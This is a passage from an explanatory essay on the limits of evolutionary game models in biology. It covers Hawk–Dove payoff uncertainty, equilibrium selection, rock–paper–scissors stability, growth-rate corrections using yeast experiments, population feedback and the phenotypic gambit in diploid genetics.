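The predicted share of Hawks ranges from about 27% to 60%. Only contests between two Hawks cause injuries, and their share of all contests is the square of this, so it ranges from 7% to 36%. Yet every cell in the table gives a mixture of Hawks and Doves, and in every row the share of Hawks falls as C rises. If the biologist has overestimated both V and C by 20%, perhaps by counting too many calves throughout, the errors cancel and the prediction is still 40%.

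The further V is below C, the safer the mixture is. With these values, Hawks would not take over until the true V was 43% above its estimate and the true C was 43% below. If the estimates were V = 4.5 and C = 5, errors of 20% in the same directions would be more than enough.

Real measurements can be less precise than that. The stag's C of 5 came from multiplying a one-in-four chance that a wound is fatal by 20 future calves. If that chance was estimated from watching 20 wounded stags, five of which died, the usual 95% confidence interval for the death rate would run from about 9% to 49%. C could then be anything from 1.7 to 9.8, and the predicted share of Hawks anything from 20% to 100%. With so few stags, even the kind of outcome, a mix of Hawks and Doves or all Hawks, is uncertain. Numeric predictions sometimes succeed, notably for sex ratios, but Hawk–Dove depends on two quantities that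 are hard to measure.

When both differences are negative, the same formula gives a threshold instead of a resting point. Strategy 1 wins if it starts above x and loses if it starts below. For Tit for Tat against constant defection, with the payoffs above and a game of n rounds, where n is at least three, the threshold is 1/(2n − 3). Tit for Tat needs to start above a third of the population if the animals meet three times, about 6% if they meet ten times, and about 3% if they meet twenty times. A biologist who knows only that the animals meet "several times" can predict that the winner depends on the starting mix, but may not be able to predict which strategy will win.

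### Predicting a direction

A biologist can test a prediction such as "more harmful fights, fewer Hawks" without measuring any payoffs, by comparing species, places or seasons in which the value of the prize or the harm from fighting clearly differs. Leimar and McNamara give the example of fig wasps, whose males fight dangerously over the females that emerge in the same fig. Game theory predicts more dangerous fighting where a win now is worth a lot compared with later chances to breed, and across species injuries are more severe where fewer females emerge. Another contest model, in which rivals gradually assess each other, predicted the order of events in fights between males of the cichlid *Nannacara anomala*. Displays that took little effort came early, and more demanding behaviour that revealed more about strength came later, in the longer fights between well-matched males.

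But predictions of direction are not always reliable, because the direction can depend on the payoff values. Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid environmental change in games*, looked at how changing conditions affect the average payoff in Hawk–Dove. At the stable mix, every animal averages (V/2)(1 − V/C). Raising C always raises this average, because the animals fight less. With V = 2, doubling C from 5 to 10 cuts the share of Hawks from 40% to 20% and raises the average payoff from 0.6 to 0.8. A more valuable prize raises the average only while V is below half of C. With C = 5, increasing V from 2 to 2.5 raises the average to 0.625, but at V = 4 it falls to 0.4, because the losses from extra fighting outweigh the gain from a better prize.

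These results describe a population that has reached its new stable mix. What happens straight after the change depends on how the animals produce the mix of Hawk and Dove plays, which the payoff table doesn't specify. Trimmer and colleagues start from V = 1 and C = 2, where half of all plays are Hawk and the average payoff is 0.25, and then cut the prize to 0.5. If the population consists of lifelong Hawks and lifelong Doves, the Hawks now get −0.125 and the Doves 0.125. If instead every animal plays Hawk at random half the time, they all average zero. If the animals can judge the prize and adjust, they play Hawk only a quarter of the time and average 0.1875. When the prize rises to 1.5 instead, the average payoff goes up to 0.5 in the two populations that don't adjust and down to 0.1875 in the one that does, although the game and the stable mix were identical at the start.

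Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger "client" fish, but they prefer to bite off some of the client's mucus. Leimar and McNamara describe a model that included how cleaners forage on a client, in which service could get better or worse as more clients competed for each cleaner. By analogy with economic markets, service should get worse, but a field experiment failed to confirm this.

### Three kinds of imprecision

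Levins thought that general models in biology are imprecise in three ways, and game models are imprecise in all three. First, they omit factors that have small effects, or that have large effects only in rare cases. Hawk–Dove, for example, leaves out the hard winter that kills every wounded stag and the third stag that slips in while two others are fighting. These omissions might hardly matter in most years but make the predicted share of Hawks badly wrong in one year out of ten.

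General models also leave the exact form of their functions unspecified. Levins and his collaborators often assumed only that a curve rises or falls, or bends one way or the other, so that their results would hold for any curve of that general shape. Similarly, many results in game models require only that fitness increase with payoff. That is enough to determine which player does better in a given contest, but a strategy's stable share of the population can still depend on whether the modeller uses the linear or the exponential formula to convert payoff into fitness.

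Finally, sufficient parameters such as payoffs omit information about the events they summarize, and each later step in analyzing a game omits more. With two strategies, the replicator equation uses only two differences between the four payoffs, and the stable share of each strategy depends only on the ratio of those differences.

Levins accepted this imprecision in exchange for generality and realism. He wrote that biologists are in the long run concerned with qualitative results, and that quantitative ones matter only for testing hypotheses. He wanted to predict inequalities, such as a difference between tropical and temperate species. He pointed out that the founders of population genetics assumed a constant environment although they knew that environments vary. They wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolutionary change. If the strength of selection varies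 between 0.001 and 0.01, the result lies between those for the two constant values, so they didn't need a more exact description to answer that question.

His remark about testing hypotheses is a bigger concession than it looks, though. A prediction that the share of Hawks will fall has a fair chance of coming true by luck, and almost any theory in which animals avoid getting hurt would predict the same. A prediction that the share will be 40% is much less likely to be right for the wrong reason.

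### Games with many equilibria

Better measurements would narrow the range of predicted Hawk shares, but in some games even perfect measurements would not yield a single number. When all players have the same options, a Nash equilibrium is a strategy that is a best reply to itself, so nobody gains by being the only one to switch. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, and many games have a large number of Nash equilibria.

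Exact prediction is hardest in repeated games. Suppose two animals play the Prisoner's Dilemma, again with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and are likely to keep meeting for a long time. Both follow the rule "cooperate in even rounds and defect in odd ones, but if either of us ever departs from this, defect forever", which gives them an average of 2 per round. An animal that defects in an even round gets 5 instead of 3 once, but from then on it gets 1 per round instead of 2, so it loses in the long run. The rule is therefore an equilibrium. The same reasoning works for cooperating in every round, in one round out of ten, or never. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem. It makes the model compatible with any level of cooperation, from none to complete.

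According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people first hoped that evolutionary game theory would help economists choose between equilibria, but it turned out to have a similar problem, including several competing definitions of stability. The second ESS condition is of limited help. In *Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem*, André (2023) notes that only the highest level of cooperation satisfies this condition in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but he considers it a weak force because it works through encounters between rare mutants. Leimar and McNamara report that the game has many ESSs if players sometimes make mistakes.

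André's own proposal starts from the fact that evolution is gradual. Mutations with small effects are more common than mutations with large ones, so they tend to come first. He therefore allows a new strategy to replace the old one only if it does better against the old one than any strategy requiring a smaller change does. To measure the size of a change, he writes each strategy as a simple machine with internal states and counts the differences between the machines.

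In one bargaining game, two animals each claim part of a resource. Each gets what it claimed if the claims add up to no more than the whole, and otherwise both get nothing. If animals can tell who came from the left and who from the right, then "left takes 70%, right takes 30%" is an equilibrium, and so is every other split. But suppose their ancestors ignored left and right and always claimed 40%. A mutant that claims 60% when it comes from the left and 50% when it comes from the right does better than the ancestors, but a simpler mutant that always claims 60% does better still, so the ability to tell left from right never spreads. The only equilibrium that evolution can reach from there is an equal split.

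In Hawk–Dove the method gives a different answer. Hawk and Dove do equally well at the stable mix, so even a tiny difference between roles can make one strategy better than the other. If animals that arrive first happen to play Hawk a little more often, second arrivals do better by giving way a little more often, and the difference grows until first arrivals always play Hawk and second arrivals always play Dove. (The roles could also be reversed.) Half of all plays are then Hawk, whatever V and C are, and no animals are injured, unlike in the basic model.

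For the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposal rules out too much. A population of defectors is already at an equilibrium, so by André's definition it stays there, and reciprocity can't evolve. He takes this as a sign that the Prisoner's Dilemma is the wrong model of reciprocity. In an alternative game, an investor doesn't know whether helping a partner will bring a net benefit by itself, only if the partner rewards the help, or not at all. The investor therefore has a reason to help once and see what happens, even among partners that never reward anyone. Once investors do this, partners benefit from rewarding them. The intermediate equilibria disappear, leaving one with full reciprocity and one with none.

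That is a big reduction but not a unique prediction, and it depends on the ancestral strategy and on how one counts changes. André admits that the real distance between two strategies is a matter of biochemistry that no simple model can measure. A 2025 revision of the preprint, *Evolutionary parsimony*, calls the approach a heuristic approximation that ignores the unlikely case of a large mutation arriving early. The argument is also weaker for cultural evolution, where someone can invent a complicated rule in one step and others can copy it.

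### When the kind of outcome depends on sizes

With two strategies, the signs of the payoff differences are enough to tell which of the four outcomes in the table will occur. With three, their sizes can also matter. The standard example is rock–paper–scissors, in which each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third. Traulsen and Hauert mention the mating strategies of certain lizards as a real case.

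*Universal scaling of extinction time in stochastic evolutionary dynamics* uses a simple version of the game in which a win is worth g, a loss costs 1 and a tie is worth nothing. A population with equal numbers of the three strategies is at rest because all three do equally well. Whether it returns to that state after a disturbance depends on g, even though the signs of the payoffs are the same for every positive g.

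The second ESS condition explains why. A player who mixes the three moves equally and one who always plays Rock both average (g − 1)/3 against an equal mixer. Against Rock, the equal mixer wins, ties and loses equally often, so it again averages (g − 1)/3, while Rock only ties with itself and gets 0. The equal mixer therefore resists invasion by Rock if g is greater than 1, and the same holds for any other mixture. The population spirals back to equal shares if wins outweigh losses (g > 1), spirals outwards if losses outweigh wins (g < 1), and circles forever at its starting distance if g = 1.

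Hofbauer and Sigmund give a general condition for when the six payoffs, three wins and three losses, are unequal. With ties set to zero, the mixture of all three strategies is stable if the product of the wins is greater than the product of the losses. A biologist who could measure each payoff to within 20% would be sure of stability only if the estimated product of the wins were at least 3.4 times that of the losses. If the two estimated products were close, the biologist could not predict even the kind of outcome, which here is whether all three strategies will persist.

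Adami and colleagues simulated the unstable version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, with losses twice as large as wins. In an infinite population, the replicator equation produces ever wider swings from nearly all Scissors to nearly all Rock to nearly all Paper and back to Scissors. In their finite population of 1,024, two of the three strategies soon died out, and which one survived depended on chance. Small populations can lose strategies by chance even when the mixture is stable.

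A detail that the basic game leaves out can also change the result. In *Mistakes can stabilise the dynamics of rock-paper-scissors games*, Kleshnina, Streipert and colleagues (2021) let individuals in the unstable version of the game sometimes play a move they didn't intend. These mistakes can break the cycle and leave a stable population in which only one strategy survives.

The number of possible outcomes grows quickly with the number of strategies. Hofbauer and Sigmund count 33 typical patterns for three strategies, compared with a handful for two. For four, they thought a complete classification was out of reach, and computer simulations show populations that fluctuate chaotically and never settle down. Mathematicians have since made progress on special cases. *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies* (2026) finds exactly five classes in which all four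 strategies can coexist, within a restricted family of games related to the g = 1 version of rock–paper–scissors.

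## When the payoffs of the game alone give the wrong answer

The calculations so far have assumed that Hawks and Doves differ only in how well they do in contests. Suppose instead that Hawks need heavier muscles, and that feeding these muscles leaves each Hawk with half an offspring fewer, whether or not it ever fights. With V = 2 and C = 5, a Hawk's advantage over a Dove was (2 − 5x)/2, where x is the share of Hawks. It is now (2 − 5x)/2 − 0.5, which reaches zero at x = 0.2, so the stable share of Hawks drops from 40% to 20%. If the muscles leave each Hawk with one offspring fewer, Hawks have no advantage even when they are rare, and they die out.

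Heavy muscles impose a loss only on Hawks, while the noisy Hawks that attract predators endangered every animal that met them, and their effect cancelled out. A modeller who knows about the muscles can correct the table by subtracting 0.5 from both of the Hawk's payoffs. This works because the payoffs depend only on the shares of the two strategies. In many populations the animals also affect one another through their numbers, for example by eating the same food, and then the size of the correction changes with the size of the population.

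### Adding growth rates to the game

Ecologists often model competing populations with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which follow numbers of individuals instead of shares. Tarnita and Traulsen start from these equations to find out when the replicator equation can be trusted. For two types with n₁ and n₂ members, the growth rates per head are

type 1: r₁ + a₁₁n₁ + a₁₂n₂

type 2: r₂ + a₂₁n₁ + a₂₂n₂.

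Here r₁ and r₂ are the intrinsic growth rates, or how fast each type multiplies when it is rare and doesn't interact with others. The number a₁₂ is how much each member of type 2 changes the growth rate of type 1, so the four a's form the payoff matrix.

With two types, the share x₁ of type 1 changes at the rate x₁x₂ times the difference between the two growth rates. Writing N for the total population and putting in the two expressions above gives

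rate of change of x₁ = N x₁x₂ [(r₁ − r₂)/N + f₁ − f₂],

where f₁ = a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂ and f₂ = a₂₁x₁ + a₂₂x₂ are the average payoffs from the game. The N in front affects only the speed. Without the fraction inside the brackets, this is the replicator equation.

The fraction disappears if the two intrinsic growth rates are equal, and it approaches zero if the population grows without limit. If the growth rates differ and the population levels off, the fraction remains. The direction in which the share x₁ moves can then depend on N, so the equation for x₁ must include N.

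Tarnita and Traulsen argue that (r₁ − r₂)/N can matter even for microbes, which live in populations of billions. If a population levels off at a billion, each cell has only a minute effect on the others, so the payoffs are also minute. Near the point where f₁ equals f₂, even a very small extra term can decide which type gains.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperators survive

Their main example uses these payoffs:

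| | Effect of each cooperator | Effect of each defector |
|---|---|---|
| On a cooperator's growth rate | −3 | −5 |
| On a defector's growth rate | +1 | −4 |

The payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since 1 > −3 > −4 > −5. Most are negative because individuals crowd each other, which keeps the population from growing forever. One unit of population could be a million cells.

If defectors have an intrinsic growth rate of 1, a population made up only of defectors grows until 1 − 4n₂ = 0, which happens at n₂ = 0.25. Rare cooperators in this population grow at the rate r₁ − 5 × 0.25, or r₁ − 1.25, where r₁ is their intrinsic growth rate. If r₁ is also 1, this rate is negative and the cooperators disappear, as the replicator equation predicts, but if r₁ is above 1.25, they spread.

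They never get rid of the defectors, though. Cooperators on their own stop growing at n₁ = r₁/3, and a rare defector among them grows at the rate 1 + r₁/3, which is always positive. Solving for the point where both types stop growing gives the following:

| Cooperators' intrinsic growth rate | Number of cooperators | Number of defectors | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
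| 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 38% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 61% |

A model could leave out a 10% difference in growth rates here and still predict the right kind of outcome, but a 50% difference changes that outcome from defectors winning to both strategies coexisting. Once they coexist, a larger difference changes only the numerical result.

In the simpler model, subtracting the same number from both payoffs against a defector doesn't change what the replicator equation predicts. That rule also fails here. Subtracting 4 makes the payoffs −9 and −8, which lowers the growth advantage that cooperators need from 25% to 12.5%, because this threshold depends on the ratio of the two payoffs, not their difference.

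Tarnita and Traulsen show that other growth rates can turn a game in which type 2 always wins into one in which the types coexist, the starting numbers decide which type wins, or type 1 always wins. If type 2 would die out on its own, it can survive only with the help of type 1. If both growth rates are negative and each type crowds itself, as in this example, both types die out, which is not one of the four kinds of outcome. Tarnita and Traulsen conclude that "Prisoner's Dilemma" is a misleading name for a table like this one when growth rates differ, and they object to the word "cooperation" for similar reasons.

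Unequal growth rates might also help explain how all three strategies could come to coexist in rock–paper–scissors. Suppose mutants arrive one at a time. With equal growth rates, Paper replaces Rock, Scissors then replaces Paper, and the population never contains all three. Tarnita and Traulsen give Rock an intrinsic growth rate of 2.5 and the other two a rate of 1. Rock and Paper can then coexist, and Scissors can join them when it arrives.

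### Yeast that share sugar

Tarnita and Traulsen's real example is baker's yeast. This yeast prefers simple sugars such as glucose, but it can live on sucrose if it releases invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose. This happens near the cell wall, and about 99% of the simple sugar drifts away before the cell can take it up. Making the enzyme takes resources, so a cell that makes none and lives on its neighbours' sugar seems better off.

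In 2009 Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden published an experiment in which they mixed strains that made invertase with strains that couldn't. If this were a Prisoner's Dilemma, the non-producers should have taken over, but both types persisted. Whatever the starting proportions, "you always end up with equilibrium," Gore says in MIT News' *The games microbes play*.

Gore's team explained this by the 1% of the sugar that a producer keeps. When producers are rare, there is little free sugar, and a producer gains more from that 1% than it loses by making the enzyme. Non-producers do better once producers are common, because free sugar is then plentiful. The team called this a snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck behind the same pile of snow. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. The payoffs are ranked as in a Prisoner's Dilemma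 except that the last two swap places, so T > R > S > P, and the two strategies coexist.

Tarnita and Traulsen instead treat the same 1% as a difference in intrinsic growth rates, because a rare producer with only sucrose around it grows considerably faster than a non-producer in the same position. They argue that the coexistence was puzzling only because biologists had applied the replicator equation to a system it doesn't fit.

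The experiment doesn't show which account is right, since both allow coexistence. Tarnita and Traulsen admit that the Lotka–Volterra equations would not have predicted the result either. Under those equations, either producers die out or both types persist, depending on how much faster producers grow. Knowing this would have made the result less surprising, but predicting it would still have required measuring the growth rates.

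The strains' growth rates are hard to measure separately from the game. A biologist could grow each strain alone on sucrose, but producers in a pure culture also live on sugar released by other producers, so the result would mix the growth rate with the game. Non-producers, meanwhile, depend only partly on their neighbours, because both strains can take up sucrose directly and use it, as MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) point out in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*.

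Population size matters in these experiments too. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* points out that much theory on cooperation assumes population size stays roughly constant while strains compete. In a later experiment by Sanchez and Gore, which MIT News also reported, yeast populations that started with enough producers spiralled towards a dense mixture of both types. Those that started with too few producers or too few cells overall collapsed. A model that tracks only the share of producers can't distinguish a thriving culture from a dying one with the same proportions.

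It is less clear whether any of this happens much outside the laboratory. Gore suggested that the coexistence in his flasks might resemble the variation in invertase genes among wild yeasts, and MacLean and colleagues note that some wild-caught strains don't make the enzyme. But Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, examined 110 strains from natural habitats and found that all of them made it. The only variants were three strains from sucrose-rich nectar, which made more. Differences in the local supply of sucrose could explain such variation without any cheating.

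Pressure from non-producers doesn't always reduce production. In *Experimental evolution of yeast shows that public-goods upregulation can evolve*, Lindsay, Holder and colleagues (2024) found that strains making extra invertase evolved even when non-producers exploited them heavily.

Tarnita and Traulsen would keep the replicator equation where it clearly applies or seems as suitable as any alternative, such as in human social behaviour. That seems reasonable for models of imitation, in which strategies spread by copying and have no birth rates. Even there, one habit may be easier to learn than another regardless of payoff, which would act much like a difference in growth rates. For other organisms, they recommend the Lotka–Volterra equations or adaptive dynamics, a method that follows small changes in a trait together with changes in population size.

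### Growth rates as an extra strategy

The replicator equation can still represent different growth rates if the modeller adds a strategy. Mathematicians have long known that a Lotka–Volterra system is equivalent to a replicator equation with one more type. *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) gives a short proof of this equivalence and uses it to turn three-strategy games into two-species models.

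The extra type gets a payoff of zero against everyone. The payoff that each real type gets against it is that type's intrinsic growth rate, as *Evolutionary Data Theory* (2026) shows. For the example above, with growth rates of 2 and 1, the table becomes:

| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against the extra type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperator gets | −3 | −5 | 2 |
| A defector gets | 1 | −4 | 1 |
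| The extra type gets | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The replicator equation for these three strategies settles at 12% cooperators, 20% defectors and 68% of the extra type. Cooperators therefore make up 12 of every 32 real individuals, or 37.5%, as in the Lotka–Volterra equations.

The replicator equation can therefore represent growth differences, but the third type isn't an organism. *On the design and stability of cancer adaptive therapy cycles* (2024), which uses the same method for tumours, calls it a "fictitious" cell type and fixes its number at 1. Its share indicates how empty the environment is. The Max Planck Society's *New Study Calls for a Rethink of Cooperation in Biology* (2025), a press statement about Tarnita and Traulsen's paper, acknowledges that the framework can include growth differences this way and describes the extra type as artificial.

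The two sides can agree on all of this, but they disagree about whether biologists should start from a table with two strategies and assume that it is complete. The modeller could not have worked out any of the entries in the added row and column from the original four payoffs. Someone has to find out how fast each type grows without the game.

Growth rates alone can be just as misleading. *The balance between intrinsic and ecological fitness reveals hidden regimes* (2025) separates intrinsic fitness from the effects of interactions within a replicator equation and applies the result to published data on microbes and cancer cells grown together. The type with the intrinsic advantage kept it in some mixtures, but in others interactions between the types cancelled or reversed it.

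### What an animal has left to lose

Growth rates are missing from the payoff table. V and C are in it, but they too depend on the rest of an animal's life. The stag's C was 5 because a quarter of wounds were fatal and a healthy stag could expect 20 more calves. Leave the wounds as they are and change only his prospects:

| Future calves | C | Predicted share of Hawks when V = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 40% |
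| 16 | 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 8 or fewer | 2 or less | 100% |

A modest error in estimating how many more calves the stag will father changes only the predicted proportion of Hawks. But if he can expect fewer than eight, C falls below V, and all-out fighting replaces the mixture of Hawks and Doves. Although his rivals' antlers are as dangerous as before, he has fewer future calves to lose if he is injured.

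Honeybee queens, which fight to the death over a colony, are an extreme case. A queen that backs down has no other way to reproduce, so a queen killed in the fight loses almost no future offspring. Leimar and McNamara note that the queens fight even though they are probably related, which ought to favour some restraint.

Male fig wasps are in a similar position. In many species they have no wings, so they look for mates inside the fig where they grew up and die there after the winged females leave. A male that avoids a fight can't look for mates in another fig. *Male–male aggression peaks at intermediate relatedness in a social spider mite* describes a comparison of fig wasp species by West and colleagues, which found that aggression was higher where females were scarcer, as described earlier, but no lower where the males in a fig were more closely related.

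Comparisons between fig wasp species always leave some doubt, because the species differ in many ways. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* reports a similar contrast within one species of worm that breeds inside dead insects. Males of the founding generation have few rivals, and a single insect can feed several generations and as many as 300,000 worms. In more than half of the pairs of founder-type males, one killed the other. Males of the type that develops later, inside the insect, hardly ever killed, because they have so many rivals that removing one gains them little. Here it is mainly the prize that changes, but a modeller may still need different payoff tables for two males of the same species because of when they were born.

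### Payoffs that depend on everyone else

An animal's prospects also depend on how the rest of the population behaves. The stag can expect 20 more calves if his rivals go on fighting as they do now. If more of them became Hawks, he would probably die younger, so he would have fewer future calves to lose from a wound, and fighting would become more attractive. A table with a fixed C leaves out this feedback.

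Parental care gives a clearer example, because every chick has one father and one mother. In a hypothetical population of 100 male and 110 female birds, each female breeds once a season. Every male first pairs with one female, which leaves ten females without a mate. Two parents can raise four chicks and a mother alone can raise three, so a male that stays fathers four. A male that deserts fathers three, plus another three if he finds one of the ten unpaired females.

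Suppose a biologist studies these birds when 20 of the males desert. Ten of them find a second mate, so deserters average 4.5 chicks, while males that stay average four. If the biologist enters these averages in a payoff table, the model predicts that desertion will take over. But if all 100 males deserted, an average of 4.5 would require 50 second broods, and only ten females are available to produce them. Deserters would actually average 3.3 chicks, fewer than the four a male would have by staying. Desertion spreads only until 30 males desert, when both kinds of male average four.

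Each payoff in the first table was measured accurately, but one that held at 20% desertion was wrongly assumed to hold at every other level. That assumption led the model to predict a complete takeover instead of a stable mixture.

### Costs made of births and deaths

C is hard to measure because it consists partly of offspring that never existed. Argasinski and Broom (2012) raise this problem in *Ecological theatre and the evolutionary game* and rebuild Hawk–Dove from births and deaths, which a field biologist can count.

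Let W be the number of offspring that the winner of a contest has, and let d be the chance that a Hawk dies in a fight with another Hawk before it can breed. After such a fight, a Hawk is still alive with probability 1 − d. It then counts as one individual plus, on average, half of W. The expected change in numbers is

(1 − d)(1 + W/2) − 1 = (W − d(W + 2))/2.

This has the familiar form (V − C)/2, with V = W and C = d(W + 2). The cost includes the value of the prize, W, because a Hawk that dies loses both its life and its chance of the offspring it was fighting for.

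A modeller therefore can't change V and leave C alone. With d = 0.6 and W = 2, C is 2.4 and the stable share of Hawks is 83%. If W falls to 1, C falls to 1.8 and the share falls to 56%. Keeping C at 2.4 would correctly predict a fall, but to 42%, which is 14 percentage points too low.

The formula also implies that, in the classical game, Hawks and Doves can coexist when W is 2 only if d is above one half, meaning that more than half of the Hawks that fight each other die. Argasinski and Broom take this as a sign that the classical game leaves out too much. In that game, Doves never die and the population grows without limit.

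The model also includes deaths from other causes, and crowding that kills a larger fraction of newborns as the population approaches a ceiling of 10,000. Crowding affects the young of Hawks and Doves equally, but it still changes the balance between the two strategies because it makes the prize smaller without making fights any less deadly.

In one simulation, W is 5, d is 0.8 and 1% of the adults die of other causes. With these values and almost no crowding, the population would balance at about 90% Hawks. The simulation starts with 20 animals, a fifth of them Hawks. The Hawks increase at first, but they decline as the population fills up and end at 1.3%. Both strategies survive, so only the proportions change, but the change is large.

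In another simulation, crowding determines whether Hawks take over. W is 10 and d is 0.5, so the simple formula gives a C of 6 and predicts that Hawks will take over from any starting point. Argasinski and Broom run the simulation twice, starting with 5% Hawks each time. Hawks do take over when the population starts at 20 animals, but when it starts at 9,763, it settles at 26% Hawks. In the small population, most newborns survive and a win is worth a lot, so Hawks multiply. By the time the population has grown, there are so many Hawks that their fights keep numbers down, which keeps newborn survival high and fighting advantageous. The replicator equation can't produce this difference, because both populations start with the same share of Hawks.

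How far this applies to real animals depends on how crowding affects them. Argasinski and Broom also sketch a variant in which crowding leaves fewer resources that an animal can get without a fight. They expect Hawks to do badly at low density and well at high density, the reverse of the first simulation. A biologist who knows only that a population is crowded can't tell whether crowding favours Hawks or Doves.

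### A payoff table that evolves

Over longer periods, natural selection can change the payoff table, because it acts on the weapons and skills that determine how much harm a fight does. In *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, Király, Varga and colleagues (2024) examined whether selection would make fights less harmful. Each animal in their model inherits a probability of playing Hawk and a level of fighting ability. Ability affects its chance of winning an escalated fight and the harm from losing one.

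Király and colleagues found no general tendency towards milder fights. They assume that behaviour evolves much faster than ability, so the share of Hawks has time to settle at V/C at each stage. The share of Hawks multiplied by C therefore always equals V. They call this a "conservation law" and find it surprising, although it follows in one step from the formula for the stable share.

Oddly, more dangerous weapons can leave a population better off in this model. When C doubled in the earlier example, two Hawks met only a quarter as often, so the average loss from injuries per contest fell from 0.8 to 0.4.

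In their worked example, V is 1 and losing to an evenly matched opponent reduces an animal's payoff by 4. More ability always improves the chance of winning, but past a certain point it also makes injuries worse, as courage might when it turns into recklessness. Selection stops at an intermediate ability, with 25% Hawks. C is 4 in any population of equally able animals, so the evolution of ability changes neither C nor the share of Hawks. Király and colleagues also give examples in which selection stops where C is higher than at nearby levels of ability, and others where it is lower. Since they assume throughout that C stays above V, changes in the payoffs can shift the share of Hawks but can't eliminate the mixture of Hawks and Doves.

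Real animal weapons have evolved in more than one direction. Leimar and McNamara cite the biologist Douglas Emlen's summary that weapons tend to start out small and very dangerous, like short, sharp horns. Later versions are often larger and more elaborate, and rivals use them to judge each other's strength. The stings of honeybee queens and the jaws of male fig wasps have instead remained efficient at wounding and killing. These animals have little or no future to protect if they lose a fight.

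## Leaving out genetics

In the Hawk–Dove game, a Hawk's offspring are all Hawks. But a real stag gets half of his genes from each parent, many genes may affect how readily he fights, and the effect of one gene can depend on which others he carries. Biologists who watch stags fight have usually known none of these details, and most have studied the fights without them.

In 1984 the biologist Alan Grafen named this practice the phenotypic gambit. An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, including its behaviour. The gambit is to study a behaviour as if offspring always inherited their parents' strategy, and as if mutation were common enough to give every strategy a chance to spread. It is a gambit because the researcher leaves out the genetics, which are usually unknown, and bets that they would seldom matter. Critics complain that researchers who model cooperation often make the same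 bet without studying any particular behaviour.

*Adaptive Topographies and Equilibrium Selection in an Evolutionary Game* states the assumption more technically, saying that selection acts as if a single haploid locus controlled the trait. A locus is a gene's place on a chromosome, and a haploid organism has one copy of each gene. The assumption sacrifices little accuracy for haploid organisms that reproduce without sex. Van Cleve (2023) notes in a review, *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, that in the simplest genetic model of these organisms, the population settles exactly where the ESS test predicts. Models of imitation mostly avoid the problem too, since a person can copy a whole habit from someone else. The assumption is riskier for diploid animals such as deer, which have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass only one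 to each offspring.

### One gene with two alleles

Suppose a single gene with two versions, or alleles, A and a, determines whether an animal is a Hawk or a Dove. Let p be the frequency of A among all copies of the gene in the population. If the animals mate at random, a fraction p² of the offspring are AA, 2p(1 − p) are Aa, and (1 − p)² are aa.

If only AA animals are Hawks, the gambit works. With V = 2 and C = 5, the game predicts 40% Hawks, which occurs when p, the frequency of A, is about 0.63, since p² is then 0.4. Strategies don't breed true, because a quarter of the offspring of two Aa Doves are Hawks. But a copy of A is in a Hawk with probability p, and a copy of a never is, so the advantage of A over a is p times the advantage of Hawks over Doves. A therefore spreads when Hawks do better than Doves, declines when they do worse, and stays at the same frequency when they do equally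 well. But the genetics affect how fast A spreads. When its frequency is 1%, only one animal in 10,000 is a Hawk, and A spreads very slowly.

Now suppose that only Aa animals are Hawks. Their share, 2p(1 − p), is largest when p is one half, and even then it is only 50%. The population can still reach 40%, with A at a frequency of about 28% or 72% depending on where it started. But if milder winters halve C to 2.5, as in the earlier example of the stags, the predicted 80% is out of reach:

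| Payoffs | Hawks predicted by the game | If only AA are Hawks | If only Aa are Hawks |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 2, C = 5 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| V = 2, C = 2.5 | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| V = 6, C = 5 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the middle row, where the population stays at 50% Hawks, Hawks average 0.875 per contest and Doves 0.5. Selection favours Hawks in every generation but does not increase their share, because half of a Hawk's offspring are Doves whichever genotype it mates with.

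The bottom row shows a more serious failure. V is greater than C there, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Doves are the cooperators. The replicator equation predicts that Doves will disappear, but they remain half of the population indefinitely, so the genetics have changed the kind of outcome. This result depends on which behaviour the Aa animals have. If they were the only cooperators, cooperation would disappear as the game predicts.

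A population can also fail to reach an ESS because its alleles don't differ enough. If AA animals play Hawk in 30% of their contests, Aa animals in 20% and aa animals in 10%, no mix of the three will bring the share of Hawk plays to 40%. Van Cleve describes a general result by Ilan Eshel and Sabin Lessard that covers these cases. With one locus, random mating and two possible behaviours, a diploid population stably maintains an ESS if some mixture of its alleles can produce it. The same holds for several loci if their effects add up. If the genes interact in more complicated ways, even a genotype with above-average fitness may not become more common.

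### The streetcar argument

The examples so far assume that the population always has the same two alleles, and defenders of the gambit object to that assumption. Suppose a mutation creates a third allele, B, whose carriers are always Hawks. In the middle row of the table, B's carriers have an average payoff of 0.875, while the population average is 0.6875. If every animal also has one offspring regardless of the game, the number of copies of B grows by a factor of 1.875/1.6875, or about 1.11, per generation while B is rare. B spreads until 80% of the animals are Hawks. In the bottom row, B takes over completely and cooperation disappears after all.

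Eshel and Marcus Feldman developed the general version of this defence in the 1980s. In 1996 Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that stops repeatedly on its way to the terminus and moves on from each stop when new passengers board. The passengers represent new alleles.

1. Selection among the existing alleles brings the population to rest. This stop may be far from any ESS if the alleles can't produce one.
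2. Eventually a mutation adds a new allele. While it is rare, its carriers have only one copy of it, and its success, like that of any rare mutant, depends on how well their average behaviour does against the residents.
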